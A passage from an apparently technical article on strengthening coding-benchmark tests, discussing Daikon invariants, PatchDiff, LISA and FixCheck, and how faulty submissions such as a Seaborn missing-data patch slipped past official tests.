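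Other experiments suggest that such a filter would miss many faults. *SemLoc* (2026), a study of locating faults in code, used Daikon to infer invariants from the passing tests of 809 faulty programs. In 451 of them, no failing test violated any invariant. Model-written invariants may do better, but Arvan and colleagues found that Oca's exposed only nine of 25 bugs, even when tests that reveal the bugs were available.

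PatchDiff is a strong alternative to invariants. It has already worked on SWE-bench Verified, it handles Python, and it provides a test with each flag. Invariants seem more promising for tasks that accept several answers and for faults hidden in internal data, as with the copied cookies.

### Turning properties into tests

Invariants, including spurious ones, can also suggest tests to add to a benchmark. One SWE-bench task concerns a function in Seaborn, a Python library for statistical charts. The function fits a curve to pairs of x and y values and must handle missing data. In the official test, whenever an x value is missing, the matching y value is missing too.

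A submission removed the missing values from each list separately, then raised an error if the lists no longer had the same length. It passed the official test because both lists lost the same rows. Yu and colleagues exposed the fault with a test in which only an x value is missing.

If a tester had recorded the number of missing values in each list over enough runs, Daikon could have reported that the two numbers were always equal. The task doesn't require them to be equal, so a tester who saw this invariant would know to try unequal numbers. The benchmark's maintainers could do this before any submission arrives, and the resulting test would apply to every submission.

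Some properties inferred from the reference solution are real requirements, but others describe only that solution or its inputs, and the tester has to remove those first. *LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (2026) describes LISA, a tool that compares Daikon's candidate invariants with the software's documentation. For a benchmark, the task text could take the place of the documentation. The paper warns that Daikon captures what the current version of a program does, so it is better suited to detecting unwanted changes than to finding existing faults.

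TestJack already uses properties in a limited way. Its instructions tell the auditing model to try random inputs on programs such as parsers and compare the results with the reference solution or, if there isn't one, with "explicit specification-derived invariants". These invariants come from the task text, and the instructions don't ask the model to infer any from program runs.

Confirming a suspicion about a submission still requires a test that fails because the submission is wrong. Molina, Copia and Gorla automate this step with a tool called FixCheck, described in *Improving Patch Correctness Analysis via Random Testing and Large Language Models*. FixCheck copies the test that revealed the original bug, changes an input value, and has a code model add assertions about the result. It then keeps the tests that fail in a similar way to the original, which helps to remove failures caused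 by incorrect assertions.

In one example, developers had repaired a Java library so that it could save an object containing a date. When FixCheck replaced the date with a whole number, saving still failed. FixCheck produced fault-revealing tests for 62% of the incorrect patches that developers had written. An inferred invariant could supply the assertion in such a test, or indicate which input to change.

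*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends expanding a benchmark's tests using known bad patches and keeping the tests that reject them. The work of finding one fault then helps to check later submissions. For the cookie task, Yao and colleagues audited three submissions and wrote four tests, which refuted 13 of the 31 submissions still under consideration. An unfair test would affect later submissions too, so a maintainer should check any property against the task text before adding it to the suite.
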